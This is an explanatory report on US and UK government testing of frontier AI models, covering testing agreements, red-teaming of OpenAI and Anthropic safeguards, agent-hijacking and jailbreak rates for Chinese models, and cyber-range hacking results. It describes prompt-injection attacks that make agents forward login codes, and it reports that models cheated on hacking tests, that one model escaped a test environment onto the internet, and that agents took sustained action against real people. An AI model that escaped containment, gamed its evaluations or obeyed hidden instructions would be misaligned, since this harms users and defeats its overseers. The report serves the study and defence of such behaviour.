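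On 5 May 2026 the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said in its announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, that it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect Commerce Secretary Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, but it did not say when or which terms had changed. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* quotes a spokesperson saying the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs". The deals came a day after reports that the White House was considering more oversight of new models, so a shift in the White House's attitude probably contributed to the expansion.

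NIST's description of the agreements' purpose shifted from safety research and "safety risks" in 2024 to national security in 2026, when it added that they would help the government understand the state of international competition in AI. It's harder to say how much the tests themselves changed. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint work on ways to probe "unexpected behaviors, misuse pathways, and failure modes", with shared datasets and procedures. That is broader than the cyber, biological and chemical risks that Lutnick singled out.

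### What happens in a test

| Part of the agreement | What is public | What is not |
|---|---|---|
| Handover | Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards | Which models, and whether the center ever holds its own copy |
| Time | Access before and after release | Any minimum number of days |
| Testers | Center staff, sometimes with experts from other agencies | How many people work on a test |
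| Setting | The 2026 agreements support classified testing | Which tests take place there |
| Results | The center gives the developer feedback | Most findings, and any right of the developer to review a report |
| Ignored findings | No penalty | Any private understanding about delay |

Testers get a much better measure of what a model can do when its safeguards are removed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a protected model refuses 90 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 6 of the other 10. Its score of 6 percent mostly reflects how often it refuses. With its refusals removed, the same model might solve 60, which is closer to what an attacker would get after breaking the safeguards. Testers can then return to the protected version to find out how hard the safeguards are to break.

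How long the center has to test a model matters about as much as which version it tests. No announcement of the 2024 or 2026 agreements promises the center a fixed period before release. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 sets a period of up to 30 days, but according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it applies only to models that pass a classified threshold for hacking ability and whose developers choose to take part.

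Classified testing keeps secret test questions off a company's ordinary servers, where they would leave a record. NIST has not explained how a developer's model gets into a classified setting, including whether it runs on government computers. This is sensitive for the companies too, because a model's trained parameters are among their most valuable property.

Outsiders learn about the results mainly when a developer or the center publishes them. OpenAI said in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that it includes summaries of outside evaluations in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models, and supports assessors in publishing more after a review for confidentiality and accuracy. Similarly, in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it named the US and UK institutes among its testers and said that it reported their findings "where possible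 and relevant". These are OpenAI's general practices, and its agreement with the center may have stricter or looser terms.

Some of this secrecy looks unnecessary. The center has good reason to withhold working attacks and classified test questions, but it could publish the number of days it gets for testing, or say whether a company can edit its reports. The UK government has published at least an outline of its cooperation with one company, the *Memorandum of understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities*. The memorandum states that it is voluntary and not legally binding, and it mentions a possible new program for sharing technical information with the UK institute, but it doesn't give the detailed terms of a test.

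The public terms set no consequences for a developer that ignores the center's findings. NIST says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", and *US to evaluate upcoming models*, an article on the May 2026 deals, noted that the administration had not disclosed any controls it would impose based on test results.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

The center doesn't have to supply all the expertise itself. In November 2024 the US AI Safety Institute set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies, and took the chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members:

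- the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency
- the National Institutes of Health.

Each member contributes specialists, equipment or other resources. Together they develop tests, assess risks and carry out red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. They cover nuclear and radiological security, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities, as well as hacking, biology and chemistry. The center's small staff could not cover that range alone. For example, it needs somebody from the weapons laboratories to judge a system's answer to a question about nuclear material.

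The Biden administration created the taskforce a year and a half before May 2026, when some coverage, including *US to evaluate upcoming models*, presented it as new. By then it had participants from more than ten agencies, making it one of the clearer cases of a safety capacity that survived the renaming and grew. But it depends on other agencies to provide experts. NIST says only that their evaluators "may participate" in tests, and the number of agencies doesn't show how many people they send.

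### More than 40 evaluations

NIST said in May 2026 that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on advanced models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month if the count starts with the August 2024 agreements, or closer to four if it starts with the June 2025 renaming. Either rate is well above the four public reports a year that NIST has promised Congress, so most of this work is not made public.

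NIST's figure of 40 evaluations is hard to interpret. The agreements cover assessment both before and after release, so the 40 were not necessarily all pre-deployment tests. The count may include several evaluations of the same model, and an evaluation could be anything from a day's run of an automated test to two months of work by specialists. NIST didn't say how many evaluations found something serious, or how many led a company to change its product or plans.

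The mention of unreleased models is more informative than the total because it shows that at least some companies handed over models before the public could use them. It doesn't show that the tests contributed to the models staying unreleased, since companies hold models back for many reasons, including cost.

### From access to repair

The joint work of 2025 is the best public record of what such access can achieve. Both institutes and both original companies took part, and the work continued after both governments had renamed their institutes.

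The US center's main case concerned ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer for its user. The center's staff used early access to learn how the system worked, and later attacked the version OpenAI released. They found two previously unreported security flaws. They first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but after more analysis they found a way past those protections that worked about half the time. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computers the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the center's report.

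The testers attacked the product when it was already in use, so this was not strictly a success for pre-deployment testing. Early access still helped, because they already knew the design. The case is a good argument for agreements that continue after release, as all five of the center's do.

The UK institute tested whether OpenAI's safeguards would stop someone who wanted help with a biological weapon. The testing started in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal guidance on biological misuse. It also let the testers read the reasoning of the AI monitors that check for misuse, and switched off selected protections so the testers could examine one part at a time. The two teams met roughly every week, and after OpenAI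 strengthened the safeguards, the testers attacked them again.

The institute's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded to some with engineering fixes and to others by changing its policy enforcement or retraining its filters. OpenAI reported that the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, the testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, a single method that gets past the safeguards on a wide range of prohibited requests. They also set off many warnings while developing one, which would probably have gotten an ordinary user banned.

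Anthropic gave both institutes similar access to its Constitutional Classifiers, filters meant to catch attempts to get dangerous help from its Claude models. The testers worked with several versions, some before the release of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and could see the filters' scores live as they tried different attacks. They found a range of weaknesses, some of which Anthropic patched individually. The company restructured its safeguards in response to one attack, because a patch would have left related attacks possible. It was still using another recent attack to improve the filters when it published its account in September 2025.

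These accounts come from organizations with a reason to present the work as a success. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is only a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also refers readers to those posts, and adds that the testing depended on non-public tools and safeguard details. Outsiders can't check which reported flaws the companies left unfixed. Still, the accounts are hard to dismiss as public relations, because the companies admitted to specific and embarrassing flaws and both governments endorsed the accounts.

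### Voluntary access and its limits

The argument for keeping the agreements voluntary is that a company that wants help will share more than a law could require. A statute has to specify what a developer must hand over, and a reluctant developer will hand over nothing more. A statute probably would not have required OpenAI to build custom versions of its safeguards for the testers, or Anthropic to keep daily contact with them at critical moments. A company may also hesitate to show its weaknesses to an agency that could fine it for them.

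The 2025 work fits this argument but doesn't prove it. OpenAI wrote that continuing collaboration can go deeper than one-off tests before a release, but a compulsory system could also allow for the time and trust that requires. The companies also clearly benefited, because they got free work from national security experts and could fix the flaws without delaying a product. A finding that would cost a company months of sales would be a harder test, and there is no public example of the center's agreements causing such a delay.

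Voluntary access is also easy to withdraw. Anthropic, which had given the UK institute extensive access in 2025, withheld a new model from the institute's pre-release testing in September 2026, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Even when access continues, a company racing a competitor to release a model may not wait for lengthy testing. The British work on OpenAI's safeguards took about three months of repeated attacks and repairs.

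American companies are under more pressure than the word "voluntary" suggests. Nick Patience, an analyst at The Futurum Group, told CIO Dive that for corporate technology buyers the May 2026 agreements were a form of "political insurance". That protection is limited, since Anthropic's partnership with the center had not prevented the Pentagon's designation of the company that March. The government can also restrict a model by other means. In June 2026 the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release, and Anthropic withdrew access to two models over a Commerce Department directive, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Nothing public in the testing agreements provides for either step. OpenAI complied, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the limited release was not the company's preferred long-term approach.

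The government already pressures developers, but without published rules, so the choice is not really between cooperation and compulsion. A law could guarantee the center a fixed period of access to each major model and leave everything beyond that to agreement. Supporters of the voluntary system might reply that lawyers would then take over the relationship and engineers would stop speaking freely, which could well happen at some companies. But a developer would still want to hear about a flaw that let strangers take over its customers' sessions, even if a law had required the test that found it.

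## What did the US center find when it tested Chinese models?

The US center found that Chinese models were less capable than the best American ones, trailing them by about eight months in spring 2026, and that AI agents running on DeepSeek's 2025 models were far easier for attackers to hijack. Its most quoted figure, a twelvefold difference in how often hijacking succeeded, compares DeepSeek only with closed American models, which people can use but not download. DeepSeek's rate was about 30 percent higher than that of an open-weight American model.

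The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed the center to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. Over the next twelve months, the center published at least five reports on Chinese models, which covered much more than politics.

| Model | Published | Capability tests | Security and safeguards | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 30 September 2025 | Yes | Hijacking and jailbreaking | Yes |
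| Kimi K2 Thinking | 12 December 2025 | Yes | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1 May 2026 | Yes | No | No |
| GLM-5.2 | 8 July 2026 | Yes | Hijacking, jailbreaking and refusals | No |
| Kimi K3 (with the UK institute) | 23 July 2026 | Hacking only | Refusals of hacking tasks | No |

### Capability and cost in the first evaluation

For the first report, the center compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Opus 4. The DeepSeek models and gpt-oss are open-weight. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the center used 19 benchmarks, or fixed sets of test tasks. Some were public, and others the center had built privately with universities and federal agencies.

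The best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark, but the gap varied by type of task. On Cybench, a set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent and V3.1 solved 40 percent. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real bugs in open-source software, Opus 4 solved 66.7 percent and V3.1 solved 54.8 percent. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, V3.1's score differed from those of GPT-5 and Opus 4 by less than two points.

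The center later found that its hacking scores slightly favored the American models. In December 2025 CAISI published the results of a search for cheating in its own test logs. GPT-5 had solved Cybench challenges three times by finding the answer online, and OpenAI's older o3 had done so once. The search found no such cases among the other models, which included DeepSeek's R1 and R1-0528. Even if each of GPT-5's three finds had earned it credit for a whole extra challenge, that would explain only 7.5 points of its 33.5-point lead over V3.1.

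The finding on cost surprised people because DeepSeek was known for low prices. NIST said that one American model did similar work for 35 percent less than DeepSeek on average across 13 benchmarks, and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified it as GPT-5 mini. The center compared the total cost of completing tasks, and a model with a low price per word can still be expensive if it writes more or needs more attempts.

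### How often attackers could hijack an agent

Agent hijacking means getting an AI agent to follow an attacker's instructions hidden in the material it reads. For example, a user asks an agent to summarize the morning's email, and one message contains instructions to forward the user's login codes to a stranger. The center simulated such situations and counted how often the agent obeyed the attacker.

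NIST reported that agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents running on American frontier models. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives the underlying rates from the center's full report, which readers can use to recalculate the ratio.

| What the attacker wanted | R1-0528 | GPT-5 and Opus 4, average | gpt-oss |
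|---|---|---|---|
| Steal two-factor login codes | 37% | 4% | 27% |
| Send phishing emails | 48% | 3% | 48% |
| Download and run malware | 49% | 4% | 28% |
| Simple average | 44.7% | 3.7% | 34.3% |

Dividing 44.7 by 3.7 gives about 12, which matches NIST's figure, while dividing it by 34.3 gives 1.3. On phishing, DeepSeek's model and OpenAI's open-weight model did equally badly.

The twelvefold figure was a good reason for a company to choose GPT-5 over R1-0528 for an agent that reads outside email. But it is weak evidence that Chinese origin caused the difference, because gpt-oss, an American model, was nearly as easy to hijack. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), from another research team, similarly reported that open-weight models lag well behind proprietary ones in safety, and that indirect attacks on the larger version of gpt-oss succeeded 32.8 percent of the time.

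The ratio also doesn't measure how often criminals hijack DeepSeek agents in practice, which depends on how many people attack them and what the agents can do. For example, an agent without access to email can't send phishing emails, whichever model it runs on. The ratio is also sensitive to small changes in the lower number. If the closed models' average had been 2 percent, the headline would have been "22 times", although DeepSeek's model would have been no less secure. Even the closed models' actual average of 3.7 percent is not safe, since an agent with that rate would obey about 37 of every 1,000 booby-trapped messages it read.

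The ranking can also change with the type of attack. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) tested attacks that exploit how an agent uses resources such as stored knowledge. The attacks succeeded 89.6 percent of the time against GPT-5.5 and 84.1 percent against DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The center's other security test covered jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that a model answers something it would normally refuse. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models. This test measures misuse by the model's user, whereas hijacking harms the user. The 94 percent figure shouldn't be applied to later DeepSeek models. *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026) reports that jailbreak attempts succeeded 9.6 percent of the time on one version of DeepSeek V3.2 and 45.3 percent of the time on another, called Speciale.

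By July 2026 the center had tested a Chinese model that did well against hijacking attacks. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers took 31 publicly known attacks, picked the one that worked best on each model in practice runs, and tried it on new scenarios involving email, calendars and documents. None of these attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June. The center also used an automated system that continually generates new attacks tailored to the model. GLM-5.2 withstood this system longer than other open-weight models did, but not as long as closed American ones.

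GLM-5.2's safeguards were less consistent. It refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, even with a jailbreak, but it never refused when the testers had it build working attacks on software step by step. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

### Repetition of Chinese government narratives

The political tests measured a risk to readers rather than a security flaw. A model that repeats the Chinese government's account of Taiwan can mislead a reader who trusts it, but it doesn't give an attacker a new way into a computer.

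Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* describes a set of 190 open-ended questions about Chinese history, politics and foreign relations. NIST reported that DeepSeek models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did. The underlying percentages are small. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that V3.1 matched such narratives in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3 percent for the American models. The fourfold difference therefore fits only the Chinese answers, since the difference in English was closer to double.

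The center ran the downloaded models on its own servers, so the leaning in the answers came from the models themselves, not from filtering by DeepSeek's website.

The language of the question mattered even more for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. Using a larger set of questions, CAISI found that the model agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese, 7 percent in English and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

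The center's later reports do not include political results, although this was the one subject that the Action Plan named for its published evaluations of Chinese models. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick in August to ask about the reported block on the center's publications and whether the center would test future models for propaganda.

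### How many months behind?

The Kimi K2 Thinking report found that the model was the most capable from China at its release but still behind the leading American models. The model solved 40 percent of Cybench, the same as DeepSeek V3.1 and far below GPT-5, though it narrowly beat GPT-5 on one mathematics contest, 93.1 percent to 91.8. The center called the progress since DeepSeek V3.1 modest, especially in hacking and mathematics. That seems too harsh for CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, where the score rose from 36.7 to 50.5 percent.

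CAISI (2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the American frontier by about eight months. The evaluation covered nine benchmarks in five areas: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. One was PortBench, an unpublished test the center built, in which a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language.

To combine such different scores, the center borrowed a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

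p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. The center found the abilities and difficulties that best fit its results, weighting the five areas equally. It then converted the abilities to a scale on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task.

On this scale V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. A 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, Opus 4.6's 199-point lead raises the odds from 1 to 1 to about 3.1 to 1, a success rate of about 76 percent. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead raises them to about 14 to 1, or about 93 percent.

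To convert the gap from points to months, the center plotted the best American and Chinese models by release date and looked for when American models had reached V4 Pro's level. The closest match was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which implied a lag of only about two months. The difference comes mostly from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored within a few points of the leading American models on mathematics contests and graduate-level science questions, but it trailed GPT-5.5 by 44 percent to 78 on PortBench and by 32 percent to 71 on a hacking benchmark. The center estimated the 32 percent score from a subset of the hacking tasks.

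The center's figure is more credible because the center chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and because two of them, including PortBench, were closed to the public, making it harder for a developer to train on the answers. But V4 Pro was barely behind in contest mathematics and far behind in hacking, so "eight months" may not describe its position on any particular task.

Later Chinese models seem to have been closer to American ones. The center found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was comparable to an American model from the previous December in overall ability and to one from February in hacking, which implies lags of about six and four months. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the UK institute estimated a similar lag for open models, of four to seven months.

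UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 a week after its release. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of these attacks.

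### Were the comparisons fair?

Eric Hartford, a developer of "uncensored" open models, attacked the first DeepSeek report as protectionism. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, he complained that the center had not compared DeepSeek with other open models such as Llama and Mistral, and predicted that such a comparison would show a weakness of open models in general.

Hartford overlooked that the comparison included gpt-oss, but the gpt-oss hijacking rates support the prediction. NIST could fairly answer that buyers choose between DeepSeek and GPT-5 and need to know how the two compare. That justifies publishing the twelvefold figure, but it doesn't explain why NIST left the gpt-oss rates out of its public summary. Including them would have taken one more sentence and changed what most readers concluded.

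A related complaint is that outsiders can't check the center's secret benchmarks. This is a real drawback, but the V4 Pro results show why the center accepts it. The model looked much better on the tests DeepSeek had selected. The low hacking score came from a public benchmark, so other researchers can try to reproduce at least that part.

Hartford's main charge was that the center had confused using DeepSeek's app with running its model on one's own computer. The app sends users' prompts to servers in China, while running a downloaded copy of the model locally sends nothing. Hartford is right about this difference, and the center's report offered no evidence of a backdoor or of spying by the model. Matsuoka also notes that a model cut off from the network can't "phone home," even if someone has planted malicious behavior in it.

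But hijacking doesn't depend on who runs the server. If an agent on a user's own laptop can read email and send messages, a hidden instruction can make it send the user's login codes to a thief. The center tested downloaded copies, so its security results apply most directly to the people Hartford was defending. They are much weaker evidence about DeepSeek's hosted service, which the center didn't test and which may have extra filters.

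The center's method does create an imbalance that Hartford didn't raise. In the GLM-5.2 evaluation, testers used American models through their developers' paid services, with all the normal protections on, including separate filters for dangerous subjects. They ran the Chinese models without added filters, so the security comparison was between finished products and bare models. CAISI disclosed this and warned that tests of the companies' hosted versions might give different results.

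The setup is realistic for misuse, because a criminal who downloads a model won't install a filter to block their own requests. The center also pointed out that a criminal can remove a downloaded model's refusals, so the test results understate the danger. But the comparison is too pessimistic for a bank that plans to run GLM-5.2 behind its own filters.

The Commerce Department's framing is harder to defend. Lutnick announced the first report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". According to the summary, DeepSeek lagged in adoption, yet downloads of its models had risen by nearly 1,000 percent since January. Ticong adds that, on one popular service, developers sent V3.1 about 25 percent more queries in its first four weeks than the American open-weight model received in its first month.

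Slanted presentation doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the center later published results that were awkward for the department. The V4 Pro report found that the model cost less than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53 percent less to 41 percent more, which reversed the 2025 finding on cost. The GLM-5.2 report called a Chinese model probably the best open-weight model in the world when it was released. A body that existed only to promote American products would be unlikely to publish either result.

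One of Hartford's objections has no good answer. The center asked American models the same political questions, but the questions could detect only Chinese government narratives, so the results can't show whether American models repeat US government narratives.

### Methods with a wider use

Most of the methods would work equally well on any country's models, and some were first used on an American one. The center's earlier hijacking experiments used AgentDojo, a public testing framework from ETH Zurich, to attack agents running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which CAISI described as one of the best models at resisting such attacks. This work led to the DeepSeek tests, and by 2026 the center had its own private benchmark and the automated attacker it used on GLM-5.2. The search for cheating was also useful for safety testing in general, since most of the successful cheats the center found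 were by American models.

Competition with China probably helped keep this work going, because it gave a small center a politically popular reason to build and publish tests. In every report, the center also had to run American models for comparison. For capability tests of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, it used versions with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. The center could use the same methods for a report on an American model.

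The rivalry had more influence over which models the center wrote about. American models appear in these reports only for comparison, so the public learned from an evaluation of DeepSeek how easily attackers could hijack gpt-oss. The rivalry also affected which risks the center examined. The reports cover what models can do, whom they obey and what they refuse, but none includes a test of whether a model tends to misbehave without being asked to. According to Khanna's letter, outside researchers reported in August 2026, weeks after the joint assessment of Kimi K3, that the model had escaped from a test environment and reached the open internet.

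## How do the institutes test models for hacking ability?

The institutes test models with questions about hacking, self-contained puzzles, and simulated networks that the model has to break into. In late 2023, models completed 9 percent of the UK institute's apprentice-level tasks. In November 2026, an OpenAI model broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in all 12 attempts, though the model's safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network.

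### Questions, puzzles and networks

Question sets are the easiest test to run. A program asks a model hundreds of questions and automatically calculates the share it answers correctly. The UK institute, which signs its work AISI, had used this method for months by September 2024. The difficulty of a question depends on how specialized the knowledge is, and human completion time is little help in setting it because an expert either knows the answer or doesn't. More computing lets a model reason for longer and check its answer, but the model still can't try anything out, so a high score shows only that it knows about hacking.

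Capture-the-flag tasks are puzzles that require hacking. The tester hides a string of text, the "flag", inside a system with a weakness, and the model passes if it returns the string. Testers repeat each task several times and report the average success rate. The UK institute sorts its puzzles into four levels, from those for technical non-experts to those for experts with more than ten years' experience.

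AISI also estimates how long each puzzle would take a human expert. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then calculates a model's **time horizon**, the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that the model completes 80 percent of the time. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. The measure is inexact because tasks that take people longer aren't always harder for models.

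A puzzle tests one skill at a time, while a real attack may take dozens of steps across many machines. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk given five days before the British institute was renamed, described its move from adapting public puzzles to building its own simulated networks, called cyber ranges. Testers record how many steps a model completes and whether it reaches the end. The institute's first two ranges were The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a company network that the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours, and Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

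Scores on puzzles and ranges both rise when a model gets more computing per attempt. Testers set this budget in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Breaking into a system takes a lot of trial and error, and a model with a larger budget can test more ideas and go back when one fails. Older models gained little from a larger budget. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular explained that many of these models had trouble keeping track of their progress and recovering from failures, so their scores soon leveled off.

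Newer models keep improving. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on the two ranges. Each tenfold increase in computing improved their performance by roughly the same amount, and the researchers saw no plateau. Models also need more tokens for tasks that would take a human expert longer, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. A fixed token cap therefore holds models back most on the longest tasks, which most resemble real attacks.

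### The UK results, 2023 to 2026

| Date | Model | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2023 | Models of the time | Apprentice-level tasks | 9% |
| December 2025 | Models of the time | Apprentice-level tasks | 50% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Expert-level puzzles | 73% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | Finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | Finished 3 of 10 |
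| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | Finished 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | Finished 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | Finished 12 of 12 |

The figures for 2023 and 2025 come from AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025. It also reported that earlier that year a model had, for the first time, completed a task meant for experts. The institute's blog listed no second edition by late October 2026, but later posts updated the trend.

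In November 2025 the institute estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Over a year, task length would grow nearly threefold at the earlier rate and almost sixfold at the later one. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. Data on software tasks from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

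Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, did much better than the trend predicted. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to finish The Last Ones. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It failed to finish Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the office-computing part of that range, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

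The institute then received a newer version of the same model, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three. That difference could be luck, because if both versions had a 45 percent chance of finishing each attempt, three or fewer successes in ten would occur about a quarter of the time, and so would six or more. The newer version's three successes on Cooling Tower are better evidence of progress, because no model had finished that range before.

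GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones, which suggested that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. By this point the puzzles were too easy to measure the best models. The suite had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time with the cap, and the sixth every time once testers removed it.

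Two problems with the tests emerged that summer. In July the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, much as the US center had found in some of its test logs. In August the institute disclosed that agents had taken sustained action against real people during a test. It had given the agents internet access to mirror an attacker's tools. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests, restricted internet access and began monitoring runs in real time. It resumed most of its evaluation work around the start of October.

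The newest results, published on 1 December 2026, come from a range called Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. The institute had planted a weak route in The Last Ones for models to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the new range had stronger security controls and no such route. Testers gave the models a connection to the network but no internet access or login details. The models' only instruction was to take administrative control of the network's research section.

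*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Some headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute's 2.5-million-token limit for puzzles would have stopped the median run about 3 percent of the way through, so a cap can hide much of what a model is able to do. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, though the institute noted that it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

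The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools rather than only applying known techniques. The institute had not seen models do this in its ranges before.

### How a range differs from a defended network

In April the institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access. The institute could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because The Last Ones had no active defenders or defensive tools and did not penalize models for setting off alarms. The institute promised ranges with endpoint detection (software that watches individual computers for signs of attack), active monitoring and real-time incident response.

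Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers, but no security team to watch for attacks and respond. This matters a great deal for an attack that takes 15 hours, because a good security team could disconnect the affected machines after one alarm in the first hour. The test can't show whether the models would have avoided detection. The omission is realistic, though, for the many small companies that have no such team.

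Other conditions also made the network easier to attack. Testers had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked badly in the simulation, and the systems lacked recent security updates. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes a setup error that gave the models more access to internal systems than intended, as if they already had a foothold in the network. In the next version, the institute plans to run separate tests starting from outside and inside the network.

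The simulated network had no cloud services or real users, which could have made it harder to attack than a real network, because there were fewer ways in, or easier, because there was less to search through. The institute described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", since better tools, a larger budget or a human guiding the model might have improved them. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

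Results on real products were more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the model on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. It solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones and 39 percent of the hard ones, but none in the top category, "Elite". The higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that the labels don't match how hard the challenges are for models. The model solved Zero Energy in every completed run but failed more than a third of Irregular's easy challenges, so success on one range doesn't mean that a model can break into any system.

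Real attacks have changed more slowly than test scores. In November 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. But it said that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and often used cheap open models or illegally resold access (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Nothing in that account resembles the original research the institute saw in Zero Energy. This is only limited reassurance, because the best open models are only months behind the closed ones.

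### What the public knows about American models

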